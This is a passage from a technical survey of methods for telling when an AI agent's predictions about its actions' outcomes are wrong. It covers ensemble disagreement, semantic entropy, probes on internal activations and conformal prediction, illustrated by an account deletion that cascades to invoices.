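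The members' predicted variances were also useless. RWM-U's code draws a random value from the predicted bell curve and trains on its squared error. On average this loss is (μ − y)² + σ², where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and y is the actual outcome. It is lowest when σ is zero, so training pushes the predicted variance towards zero however noisy the robot is. The members' predicted standard deviation for one step was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error. RWM-U's paper had interpreted the low values as a sign that the environment has little randomness. On artificial data with known noise, Singh found that this loss gave standard deviations 22 times too small, while the loss that deep ensembles use gave roughly the right values.

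These results come from one robot and one way of walking. Singh also trained no policy, so we don't know how much the missized penalty would hurt a policy's performance. Still, disagreement can rank errors well without matching their size, and the correlation of 0.90 measures only the ranking.

### Uncertainty and danger

Agents also use disagreement to avoid harm, on the assumption that uncertain plans are risky. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that crosses a 10-metre square containing eight fixed and four moving obstacles to reach a goal. The robot senses the obstacles with a lidar, which measures distances in 32 directions. At each step the planner predicts the outcomes of 50 sequences of ten actions. It picks the sequence with the lowest score, which is mainly the predicted distance to the goal plus a weighted risk term.

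With no risk term, the robot collided in 26% of 200 episodes. When the risk term was the world model's uncertainty, measured by disagreement among three models or by a similar method for a single model, collisions rose to 30% at a weight of 1 and 34% at a weight of 5. Each rate has a margin of error of about six points, so it is less certain that the uncertainty term increased collisions than that it failed to reduce them. At a weight of 5, other risk terms reduced the collision rate to 14% (a small network trained on past collisions), 11% (the predicted time until an obstacle came close) and 1% (the smallest distance to any obstacle). As predictors of collision, uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.60, the trained network 0.97 and the smallest distance 1.00.

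Wang's explanation is that the places where the model was uncertain were not the places where the robot was in danger. The correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was 0.108 overall and −0.06 near moving obstacles. Once the robot has seen an obstacle, its motion is easy to predict, so the models' predictions agree. They disagreed most in open areas with little training data, where there was nothing to hit. Penalizing disagreement therefore pushed the robot towards predictable places, including narrow gaps between obstacles.

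This experiment doesn't show that disagreement failed to detect wrong predictions, because the models may agree near an obstacle when their predictions there are correct. The planner's basic cost also has no term for collisions, so the uncertainty penalty had to substitute for obstacle information that the other risk terms supplied directly. A fairer test of whether disagreement signals wrong predictions would add the penalty to a planner that already has a cost for predicted collisions. Wang also limits the result to settings where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and a small change in movement can cause a sudden loss. But it is easy to make the same mistake elsewhere by treating uncertainty as a measure of harm. An agent that is certain a command will delete 1,240 accounts still needs to judge separately whether deleting them is harmful.

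### From a ranking to a bound

Near the training data, disagreement is good enough for deciding which forecasts to check first or which imagined rollouts to discard. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use it in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* to keep unreliable rollouts out of training and to send the agent where its model still has something to learn. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated driving, robot control and video games. A wrong score in these uses mostly wastes some data or time, so it matters less than it would in deciding whether to take an irreversible action.

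The simplest way to turn disagreement into an error bound is to collect forecasts with known outcomes, divide each error by the disagreement, and find the multiple that covers the desired share of cases. Singh did this separately for each forecast length, fitting the multiples on nine of the ten recordings and testing them on the tenth. For the published model, the share of errors within one standard deviation returned to within ten percentage points of 68% at every length. The share within two standard deviations was 84% at 100 steps instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than a bell curve implies. The multiples were also less reliable for recordings that a model had never seen. Singh trained new models to test this, and the multiples gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 combinations of model, recording and forecast length.

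The forecasts used for fitting must also resemble the ones the agent will rely on. Multiples fitted to familiar actions would give little assurance about actions like Vakalis's random ones, where disagreement had almost no relation to error. The section on conformal prediction covers what a guarantee of this kind requires. The error must also be measured in a quantity that matters, such as the runner's speed or the number of rows deleted from every table.

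When all the models confidently make the same error, no multiple of their disagreement can fix it. Suppose that in 95 of 100 test forecasts the error is at most three times the disagreement, and in the other five the models agree almost exactly on a wrong outcome. Using three times the disagreement as the error bound gives 95% coverage, but the five misses are the forecasts with the tightest bounds. If none of the models had learned about the cascade rule, the account deletion would be one of those misses, because their disagreement would be zero and so would any multiple of it.

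## Can asking a language model several times show that its prediction is wrong?

A company that runs a single language model has no ensemble to compare, but it can ask that model for the same forecast several times. Language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities they have calculated, so the same prompt can produce different forecasts. If two forecasts describe incompatible outcomes, at least one of them is wrong. If all the forecasts agree, they may be right, or they may all contain the same mistake.

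### Grouping forecasts by meaning

Semantic entropy is the spread of a language model's sampled answers after answers with the same meaning have been grouped. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, start by sampling ten answers to a question. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other when the question asks for the capital of France. Another language model, GPT-3.5 in their main experiments, judges whether one answer implies another. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, p_c is the share of the answers that fall in group c:

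SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

The natural logarithm gives a result in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). A version that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it performed about equally well.

Suppose an agent asks its world model ten times what the account deletion will do. Nine forecasts, however worded, predict that the command will remove 1,240 accounts and nothing else. The tenth predicts that it will also remove the invoices. Semantic entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33 nats. If instead five forecasts predict that only the accounts will be removed, three predict that the invoices will be removed too, and two predict that the database will reject the command, semantic entropy is −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 1.03 nats. With ten samples, the score ranges from 0, when all of them agree, to 2.30, when no two do.

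The entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it is 0.33 nats whether one forecast in ten includes the loss of the invoices or nine in ten do. An agent should therefore also look at what the groups predict. One forecast in ten suggests a risk of very roughly 10%, which at the costs used earlier is a good reason to check first, even though the entropy is low.

### How well it worked, and two alternatives

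Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all long superseded. The questions came from five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school mathematics. Some questions came with passages, which they withheld because the models made too few errors when given them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

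Leaving out the grouping step lowered the AUROC to 0.691. Entropy calculated directly from token probabilities also measures uncertainty about wording, so it can be high even when the model assigns most of its probability to one outcome, if that outcome can be described in many ways.

Another approach, used by SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023), checks one main response against the other samples. One version uses a language model trained to recognize contradictions, and gives each sentence a higher score the more the samples contradict it. An advantage over semantic entropy is that this method scores the particular forecast the agent is about to rely on. If nine of ten samples predict one outcome and the agent's forecast is the tenth, the other nine may all contradict it and raise its score.

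Contradiction checks are worse than semantic entropy at catching omissions. The forecast "The command removes 1,240 accounts" does not contradict "The command removes 1,240 accounts and their invoices", since both could be true. Semantic entropy separates them because the shorter forecast doesn't imply the longer one. A contradiction check can catch the omission only if the prompt makes the world model state that nothing else will change.

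Either approach may fail on a new model. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared detection methods on 600 responses from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.638. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct responses than for wrong ones, so warnings based on high entropy would have been worse than random ones.

### Errors that the model repeats

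Semantic entropy is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that names the target of a cancer drug correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. They say the method doesn't help with errors the model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Farquhar added in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

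The account deletion could easily be one of these. If the model assumes that deletions don't cascade, semantic entropy will be zero however many samples the agent takes.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested a related case, in which one error leads to others in the same response. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote long factual answers, and a language model with web search checked each claim. For each run of consecutive false claims, Chakrabarti compared the first claim with the rest. To score a claim, Chakrabarti took 25 responses to the same prompt, sorted them by whether they implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and computed the entropy across the three groups.

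Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower for later false claims than for the first one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were 10,900 later false claims and 2,858 first ones, so the signal was weaker for most of the errors. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model treating its first error as settled and writing text that fits it. The entropy of the model's next-token predictions rises at the first error but falls by half within one token.

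Chakrabarti calls semantic entropy blind to these later errors, which is too strong. The comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how many of them a detector would miss. The scoring may also explain some of the drop. If none of the 25 responses mentions a claim, they all fall in the "neither" group and the entropy is zero, even though the model hasn't repeated the error. Still, a long forecast could go wrong in the way Chakrabarti describes. Once a world model has written that no other table refers to the accounts, the rest of its forecast will probably be consistent with that. The agent should therefore sample whole forecasts from the beginning, because new endings to the same forecast would all contain the error.

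Repeating a question in the same words also doesn't show whether the model would answer correctly if the question were reworded. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for intermittent errors.

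When the instructions didn't mention uncertainty, 36% of the errors were confabulations in Kim and colleagues' sense. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" reduced the share to 4%, because the model expressed doubt about most of the others in at least one version. But seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50.4% of the remaining confabulations, compared with 35.9% of the semantic illusions. The results varied widely between detectors, some of which use internal activations instead of samples.

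A model that confabulates in this sense may give a different wrong answer to each version of the question, and sampling can reveal that. Sampling fails when the wrong answer is always the same. Paraphrasing the request helps if the model makes the error only under one wording, but not if it has no information about the cascade rule.

### When the sample is an outcome

The answers in Farquhar and colleagues' main experiments averaged 96 characters. A forecast of what a command will do can run to hundreds of lines, and two forecasts may differ in many harmless details. Such differences caused errors even with short answers. When the model was asked when a television service was launched, some samples gave the exact date and others only the year. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

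The question used to group forecasts can matter more than the number of samples. Suppose ten forecasts of the account deletion all include 1,240 deleted accounts and a success message, but each gives a different running time, and three include losing the invoices.

| Grouping question | Groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Does each forecast imply everything in the other? | Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 nats |
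| Do these agree on whether the command succeeds? | One group of 10 | 0 nats |
| Do these agree about what is lost? | Groups of 7 and 3 | 0.61 nats |

Suppose the agent is considering a harmless command that only makes searches faster, and its ten forecasts also differ in running time. If two forecasts count as the same only when they match in every detail, the score is 2.30 nats for both this command and the deletion. If we compare the forecasts only on what will be lost, the score is 0 for the harmless command and 0.61 nats for the deletion.

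As with an error bound, someone must decide in advance which effects count. Forecasts may match on what will be lost but differ on whether the command will email every customer. An agent could group the same samples several times, once each by losses, messages sent, money spent and changes to access rights. This requires more comparisons but no new forecasts.

Farquhar and colleagues handled long text by dividing it into claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This avoids comparing samples that cover different topics, but it checks only the claims that the text makes. To catch a forecast that omits the invoices, the agent would need to add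 a standard question, such as which other tables will lose rows.

### Tests on agents that use tools

Lin and colleagues point out that researchers designed most of these methods for a single question and answer. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether the methods still work when an agent calls tools over many turns, using five language models, including gpt-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B. Three of their four sets of tasks came from τ²-bench, where the agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The fourth came from BFCL-v4, a test of tool calling.

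For each task, Bouchard and Chauhan recorded one main run and three more at random settings, then checked how well each score predicted whether the main run had succeeded. The table gives the average AUROC over the combinations of model and task set. For each combination, they chose the best variant of each method after seeing the results, so these figures are optimistic.

| Method | Extra runs | Average AUROC |
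|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the tokens in each action | 0 | 0.628 |
| The model's own assessment of the run | 0 | 0.691 |
| Agreement of the final messages | 3 | 0.603 |
| Agreement on the types of action taken | 3 | 0.705 |
| A judge's view of whether the outcomes match | 3 | 0.686 |

Comparing final messages, the closest equivalent to comparing answers, did worst. A final message is often just the agent's report of what it did, and two runs can end with the same report after making different changes. Comparing types of action did best on average, but it ignores the details of each action, so two runs that delete different accounts with the same tool would count as agreeing.

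Token probabilities were unreliable because none of the many ways to combine them over a run worked everywhere. With gpt-4o-mini, using the least confident turn gave an AUROC of 0.72 for the shop and 0.24 for the phone company. Of the 240 results for this family of methods, 91 were below 0.5, although only 21 were clearly below it.

The judge, a small Gemini model, was prompted to treat two runs as equivalent if they made the same net changes to the same records, a criterion that would also suit forecasts. Extra lookups, retries and differences in wording don't count, and if the agent later reversed a change, only the end result counts. Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge against the databases on 1,365 pairs of runs. It recognized 93% of the pairs that matched, but 12% of the pairs it called equivalent were not, because only one of the two runs had left the database in the correct state.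 In a warning system, this kind of mistake could group a forecast that includes the loss of the invoices with one that doesn't.

Agents also repeated their failures. In τ²-bench, the judge found matching outcomes in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% where only one did and 40% where both failed. So agreement between runs is a poor sign of success for an agent that usually fails. For gpt-4o-mini on the phone company tasks, where it succeeded 11% of the time, the judge's score had an AUROC of 0.34.

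Each set has only 50 to 200 tasks, so many of the differences between methods are within the margin of error. Some simple measures also did well. For one model on the airline tasks, the number of turns had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best agreement score.

All these scores come from finished runs, so an agent that needs a warning before it acts would have to do the runs on copies of its environment. Running the account deletion three more times, for example, requires three copies of the database. A world model could replace the copies, but its errors would then affect the scores. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried resampling only the next action at each point in the airline runs, without carrying it out, and got an AUROC of at most 0.588 on only 50 tasks. The tests measured whether the agent completed its task, so they don't show how well agreement among forecasts would detect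 a false one.

### Sampling less

Drawing ten samples takes ten times as much computation as making one forecast, and comparing every pair takes up to 45 comparisons, each made in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes a method that reached the same AUROC with 59% of the samples. The method starts from a prior estimate of how the answers might be distributed over meanings and updates it after each sample. It also uses the fact that a meaning must be at least as probable as all the different sampled texts with that meaning combined. It stops sampling once its estimate of the entropy is certain enough, so easy prompts need fewer samples.

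In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) use a single answer, comparing its average and highest token entropy with the values typical of correct answers. On eight question-answering datasets and ten models, their method's performance did not differ statistically significantly from that of methods that use many samples. It is less clear that this would work for side effects. If a forecast omits the invoices, it has no tokens about them to measure, so any doubt could appear only where the list of changes ends. Small classifiers that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activations also need only one pass (the next section covers them).

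Taking only a few samples is risky when the model rarely predicts the harmful outcome. If the model includes the loss of the invoices in 5% of its forecasts, there is about a 60% chance that ten samples will all omit it, and the entropy will then show no disagreement about what is lost. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 59 samples. For a command that can't be undone, reading the database's definitions would take less work than drawing that many samples.

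## Do a model's internal activations reveal that its forecast is wrong?

Sampling uses only the text that a language model writes. For every token it reads or writes, the model also computes a vector of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. It can score a forecast while the model is generating it, so it adds almost no computation. The activations may contain signs of an error that the forecast doesn't show.

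### How to train a probe

The first step is to collect forecasts with known outcomes and label each one 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. The next is to record the activations at a chosen layer and token of each forecast. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the vector of activations, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training finds the w and b that give high error probabilities to wrong forecasts and low ones to right forecasts. It also penalizes large weights, because h can have thousands of coordinates and there may be only a few hundred labeled examples. If w·h + b is 2, the probability of an error is 0.88, and if it is −2, 0.12. The last step is to measure AUROC on new forecasts, preferably from tasks that were not in the training data.

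Probes usually work best on the middle and later layers, and the choice of token can matter a great deal. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes on different tokens in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, a probe on the last token of Mistral 7B's response had an AUROC of 0.71. A probe on the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, had an AUROC of 0.85. For mathematics, the same change raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.92.

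In a forecast of the account deletion, the equivalent token might be the number of rows or the name of a table. The forecast's omission of the invoices has no such token, so the probe would have to read the activations at the end of the forecast. Its training labels would also have to mark omissions as errors.

The labels determine what the probe's score means. Labels based on the database's replies would mark the forecast for the account deletion as right, so a company would need to base the labels on a full log of changes instead.

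### Correctness or semantic entropy as the label

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an early predictor of this kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand et al., 2026) describes the two quantities that the 2022 paper distinguishes. P(True) is the probability that an answer the model has given is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer, estimated before it answers.

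In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. They drew ten answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy and labeled it high or low. The probe learned to predict this label from the activations of a single answer. It can be trained without knowing the correct answers and then used without further sampling.

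On the kinds of questions used in training, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new kinds of questions, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on correctness may learn which topics the model tends to get wrong in one dataset, which doesn't help with another dataset. Sampling ten answers still detected wrong answers better than either probe.

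A semantic entropy probe also has the same weakness as its training label, because it is trained to give a low score to any error that the model repeats.

### Reading the question or the text

Some probes use only the model's activations on the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged these activations separately for questions a model went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong. They scored each new question by its position along the line between the two averages. They trained the probes on trivia, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88 for questions about which country a city is in, but only 0.50 to 0.60 for school mathematics problems. As few as 160 labeled questions were enough for robust results.

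On trivia, a classifier that saw only the text of the question did better than the probe for five of the six models. Errors on familiar questions can therefore be predicted partly from the kind of question, without access to the model. On the other factual datasets, the probes did better than this classifier.

A probe that reads only the question gives the same score to every forecast the model might make for an action, and it can't account for later reasoning. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested such a probe on mathematics problems with GPT-OSS-20B, which has adjustable reasoning effort. Raising the effort from low to high increased the model's accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so the activations still contained some of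 the information, in a form that a linear probe can't use.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead score each token as the model writes it. Their probes are meant to detect fabricated names, dates and citations in long answers, and each entity gets the score of its highest-scoring token. For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real entities, this version caught 72% of the fabricated ones.

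Some forecasts contain fabricated details, such as a table or record identifier that the world model invented. But Obeso and colleagues note that many errors are false relations between real things, with no fabricated entity to detect. For example, the forecast that the command will remove 1,240 accounts and nothing else contains no invented details.

### Do activations hold more than the output?

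Orgad and colleagues found cases where a model's activations contained information about which answer was right, even though the model usually gave a wrong one. They drew 30 answers to each question and used a probe on the activations to choose the one most likely to be correct. For questions where the model was mostly wrong but gave the right answer at least once, and for a few other types of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents. Probes predicted whether a task required a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, even where the model couldn't express this in its output.

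These comparisons favour the probe, because only the probe is trained on labelled examples. Yang and colleagues removed this advantage by training models to state whether they could solve a problem. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "can solve" and "can't solve". On mathematics problems, two small Qwen3 models scored 0.53 and 0.51 before training. Probes on their activations scored 0.70 and 0.71, and the models themselves scored 0.84 and 0.85 after reinforcement learning. So a probe can reveal information that a model doesn't state by default, but training the model to state it may work better.

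Neither method helps if the world model's input lacks the relevant information. Suppose two databases have the same tables but only one has the cascade rule, and the input includes the command but not the definitions. The input is then the same for both databases, so if the forecast is also the same, the activations are identical and every probe gives the two forecasts the same score. If the definitions are in the prompt but the forecast doesn't reflect them, the activations may still carry some trace of the rule, and a probe might detect it.

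Errors that come from something false the model has learned are harder to find for a similar reason. Mistral 7B got A. A. Milne's birth year wrong by ten years, and its answer was among the wrong ones that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe scored as most likely to be right. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognize types of error. These probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. This shows that repeated errors are hard to recognize from activations, though it doesn't measure how many of them an ordinary probe would miss.

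A probe can still detect a false belief if the belief tends to occur with something else in the activations. A probe trained on enough failed forecasts about deletions could learn that forecasts about deleting customer records are often wrong. It would then flag both the account deletion and the same command on a database where the deletion doesn't cascade. That warning is useful, but a simple rule that flags every deletion would also provide it.

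### New tasks and new tools

An agent often encounters tools that were not in the probe's training data. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a simple score based on the model's output values for the answer tokens. Those that did were mostly trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

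*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer for tool calls. The researchers ran 18 language models on 750 requests that each needed a tool call, and trained probes on the last token of the call to predict whether it was correct. They excluded models with too many errors from the analysis. Most of the remaining probes had an AUROC above 0.80. When they trained probes on some types of error and tested them on others, AUROC was still above 0.75 for many models.

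Differences between programming languages could explain much of this. Llama 3.3 70B was correct on 96% and 95% of the two sets of Python tasks, but on only 58% of the Java tasks and 76% of the JavaScript ones. These figures imply that a score based only on the programming language would have an AUROC of 0.78, and it would also generalize from one type of error to another. Testing the probes within a single language would show how much they add beyond identifying the language.

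The probes also raised many false alarms. To catch 90% of the wrong calls, probes on the 70-billion-parameter models had to flag about 34% of the correct ones, and probes on models with about 8 billion parameters had to flag 50 to 60%. The labels record only whether a call was correct, not what it did, so a well-formed command to delete the accounts would count as correct regardless of what happened to the invoices.

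### Failures of agents and robots

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how differences between tasks can inflate AUROC. In its example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each and fails once on the first and nine times on the second. If each run's score is the failure rate of its task (0.1 or 0.9), AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task it is 0.5, because every run has the same score.

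They then tested probes on two recent open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with ten attempts at each of 500 programming tasks. The probes read the activations after one, three, five or ten of the agent's turns. When they compared only runs of the same task, the average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The activations did encode which code repository the agent was working on, almost perfectly in some cases, and how long the run had been. The test could have missed a weak signal, but it was sensitive enough to show that an AUROC of 0.55 or more was unlikely for Laguna. In a simulation of stopping runs early to save computation, a monitor needed an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to be worthwhile.

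An agent can use a probe that recognizes hard commands to decide which commands to check first. But to choose between two forecasts for the same command, it needs a probe that separates right forecasts from wrong ones for that command, and such a probe has to be evaluated with the stricter test.

In robotics, several probes read the internal activations of a policy, the model that chooses the robot's movements. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a probe that predicts both an imminent failure and its type, so that the robot can choose a suitable correction. *ActProbe* (2026) argues that such activations mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour, which limits transfer to other tasks, so it uses only the robot's planned actions.

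*WorldGuide* (2026) applies a linear probe to a world model's internal representation of a two-armed robot. With 22 successful runs and 20 that ran out of time, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 in separating success from failure on held-out runs. These runs came from familiar tasks, and the labels recorded whether the robot finished, not whether the world model had predicted the outcome correctly.

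Few researchers have tested probes on forecasts of what an action will do. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related probe, which reads a language model's activations before a tool call and predicts whether the call is low, medium or high risk. Such a probe might flag the account deletion as high risk even when the forecast looks harmless, but it would not show whether the forecast was wrong.

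### Labels and access to the model

A company could label forecasts as right or wrong by running the commands on copies of its databases and recording every change. This is slow but happens mostly before deployment, whereas sampling requires extra computation for every forecast. Collecting enough harmful mispredictions is harder because they may be rare. A thousand test commands might include only a handful of destructive cascades, too few to train a probe to recognize them.

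Automatic labeling is cheaper but introduces errors. Obeso and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to check the entities in their training texts. When they tested this procedure on passages with planted errors, it found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Such mistakes affect both what a probe learns and how accurate it appears.

Probes also need access to activations, which companies that sell a model as an online service usually don't provide. Users can instead pass the text through an open model that has its own probe. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, and AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the same probe achieved on its own model's text. The probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller model lacked the knowledge to check it. For a forecast about a company's database, the open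 model would also need to see the definitions, or it could miss the cascade rule as the first model did.

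## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a predicted outcome?

Conformal prediction uses past errors on held-out data to build prediction sets that are guaranteed to contain the true outcome with at least a stated probability. Ensemble disagreement, semantic entropy and probes can rank forecasts by how likely they are to be wrong, but they don't guarantee how large an error can be. Conformal prediction works with any world model, however inaccurate. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) credits Vladimir Vovk and colleagues with pioneering the method in the 1990s. Its main assumption is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. An agent that acts on its forecasts can easily break this assumption.

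### From past errors to a radius

The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses calibration cases that played no part in training the world model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the steps:

1. For each of the n calibration cases, compute a score for how far the outcome was from the prediction, such as the distance between them.
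2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the share of misses one is willing to accept.
3. For a new prediction, include every outcome whose score would be no larger than that value.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the model predicts that a pushed cup will slide 12 cm, and the 90th smallest past error was 3 cm, the prediction set runs from 9 to 15 cm.

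This works because of where the new case's unknown error can rank among the 99 past ones. If the cases are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places in the combined sorted list. It is within the radius exactly when it is one of the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise this probability.

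The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but an inaccurate model gets a large radius. The radius is infinite if k is larger than n, so a finite radius requires at least 9 calibration cases for 90% coverage, 99 for 99%, and 999 for 99.9%.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, while a company usually calibrates once. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the cases are independent draws from one distribution, coverage varies between calibration sets of n cases with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). For a 90% target, that is 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and 1 point with 999. With 99 cases, a more cautious company could use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th and be about 97% certain of at least 90% coverage.

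The guarantee holds for any score, but a poorly chosen score gives prediction sets too large to be useful. One possible score is the ratio of error to ensemble disagreement described earlier. It widens the radius where the models' predictions differ, but not where they are all wrong in the same way.

### Coverage on average

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands, of which 50 are destructive. Its prediction sets contain the true outcome for 900 of the 950 harmless commands, or 94.7%, and for none of the destructive ones. Overall coverage is 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's forecasts have 95% coverage over all patients but are always wrong for those under 25.

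The agent needs conditional coverage, which means 90% coverage in each particular situation it might be in. Barber and colleagues describe earlier proofs that, when situations vary continuously, a method can guarantee this for every possible distribution only if its prediction sets have infinite expected size. This is because the calibration data almost never include the agent's exact situation, and the outcome there could be unlike anything in similar situations. Methods that assume outcomes vary smoothly can do better, but a cascade rule breaks that assumption by making outcomes differ abruptly between similar situations.

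A weaker goal is 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. Raising overall coverage to 99.5% achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most a tenth of it. But the radius then has to be large enough to include almost every calibration error. With 199 calibration cases, it equals the largest error. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can produce prediction sets that are substantially smaller on average.

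### A separate radius for each group

Coverage is much easier to guarantee for a few groups named in advance. Group-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate radius for each group from that group's past errors. For example, the radius for deletions comes only from errors in predicting past deletions. The earlier proof then applies within each group.

Calibrating separately for each group requires enough calibration cases in every group. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) applies this method to survey groups with between 32 and 355 cases. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 5 percentage points for a group of 32 and 1.6 points for a group of 355. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) also warns about groups with few cases.

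The groups can have different targets, such as 99% for deletions and 90% for searches. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends this from limiting the share of misses to limiting the average loss, so failing to predict that a table will be erased can count for more than getting a running time wrong. The method requires an upper limit on the loss in each group, and the largest loss in the calibration data can't serve as that limit. For deletions, the limit might have to be the value of the whole database.

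Average coverage can also hide failures within a group. If 5% of deletions set off a cascade, the predictions could miss every cascade and still reach 90% coverage for deletions. Splitting deletions by whether other tables refer to the deleted rows would help, but the agent would have to read the database schema to know which group a command belongs to.

Another approach calibrates only on cases that ended in harm. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that might spill a bottle. Before each short sequence of actions, a world model predicts the probability of a spill at every step. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over.

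The threshold is set using only past sequences that caused a spill. Each sequence is scored by its highest predicted spill probability, and with 99 sequences and α = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If new spills are exchangeable with past ones, the robot will accept at most 5% of the sequences that would cause a spill. Unlike average coverage, this guarantee applies specifically to harmful mispredictions.

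The guarantee requires many harmful examples, though, and it doesn't limit false alarms. Suppose a world model contains no information about cascade rules and assigns every deletion a 1% chance of damage. The threshold is then 1%, no deletion falls below it, and the agent has to stop before every one. The guarantee holds, but a rule that blocks all deletions would have the same effect without a world model.

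### When the agent changes what it does

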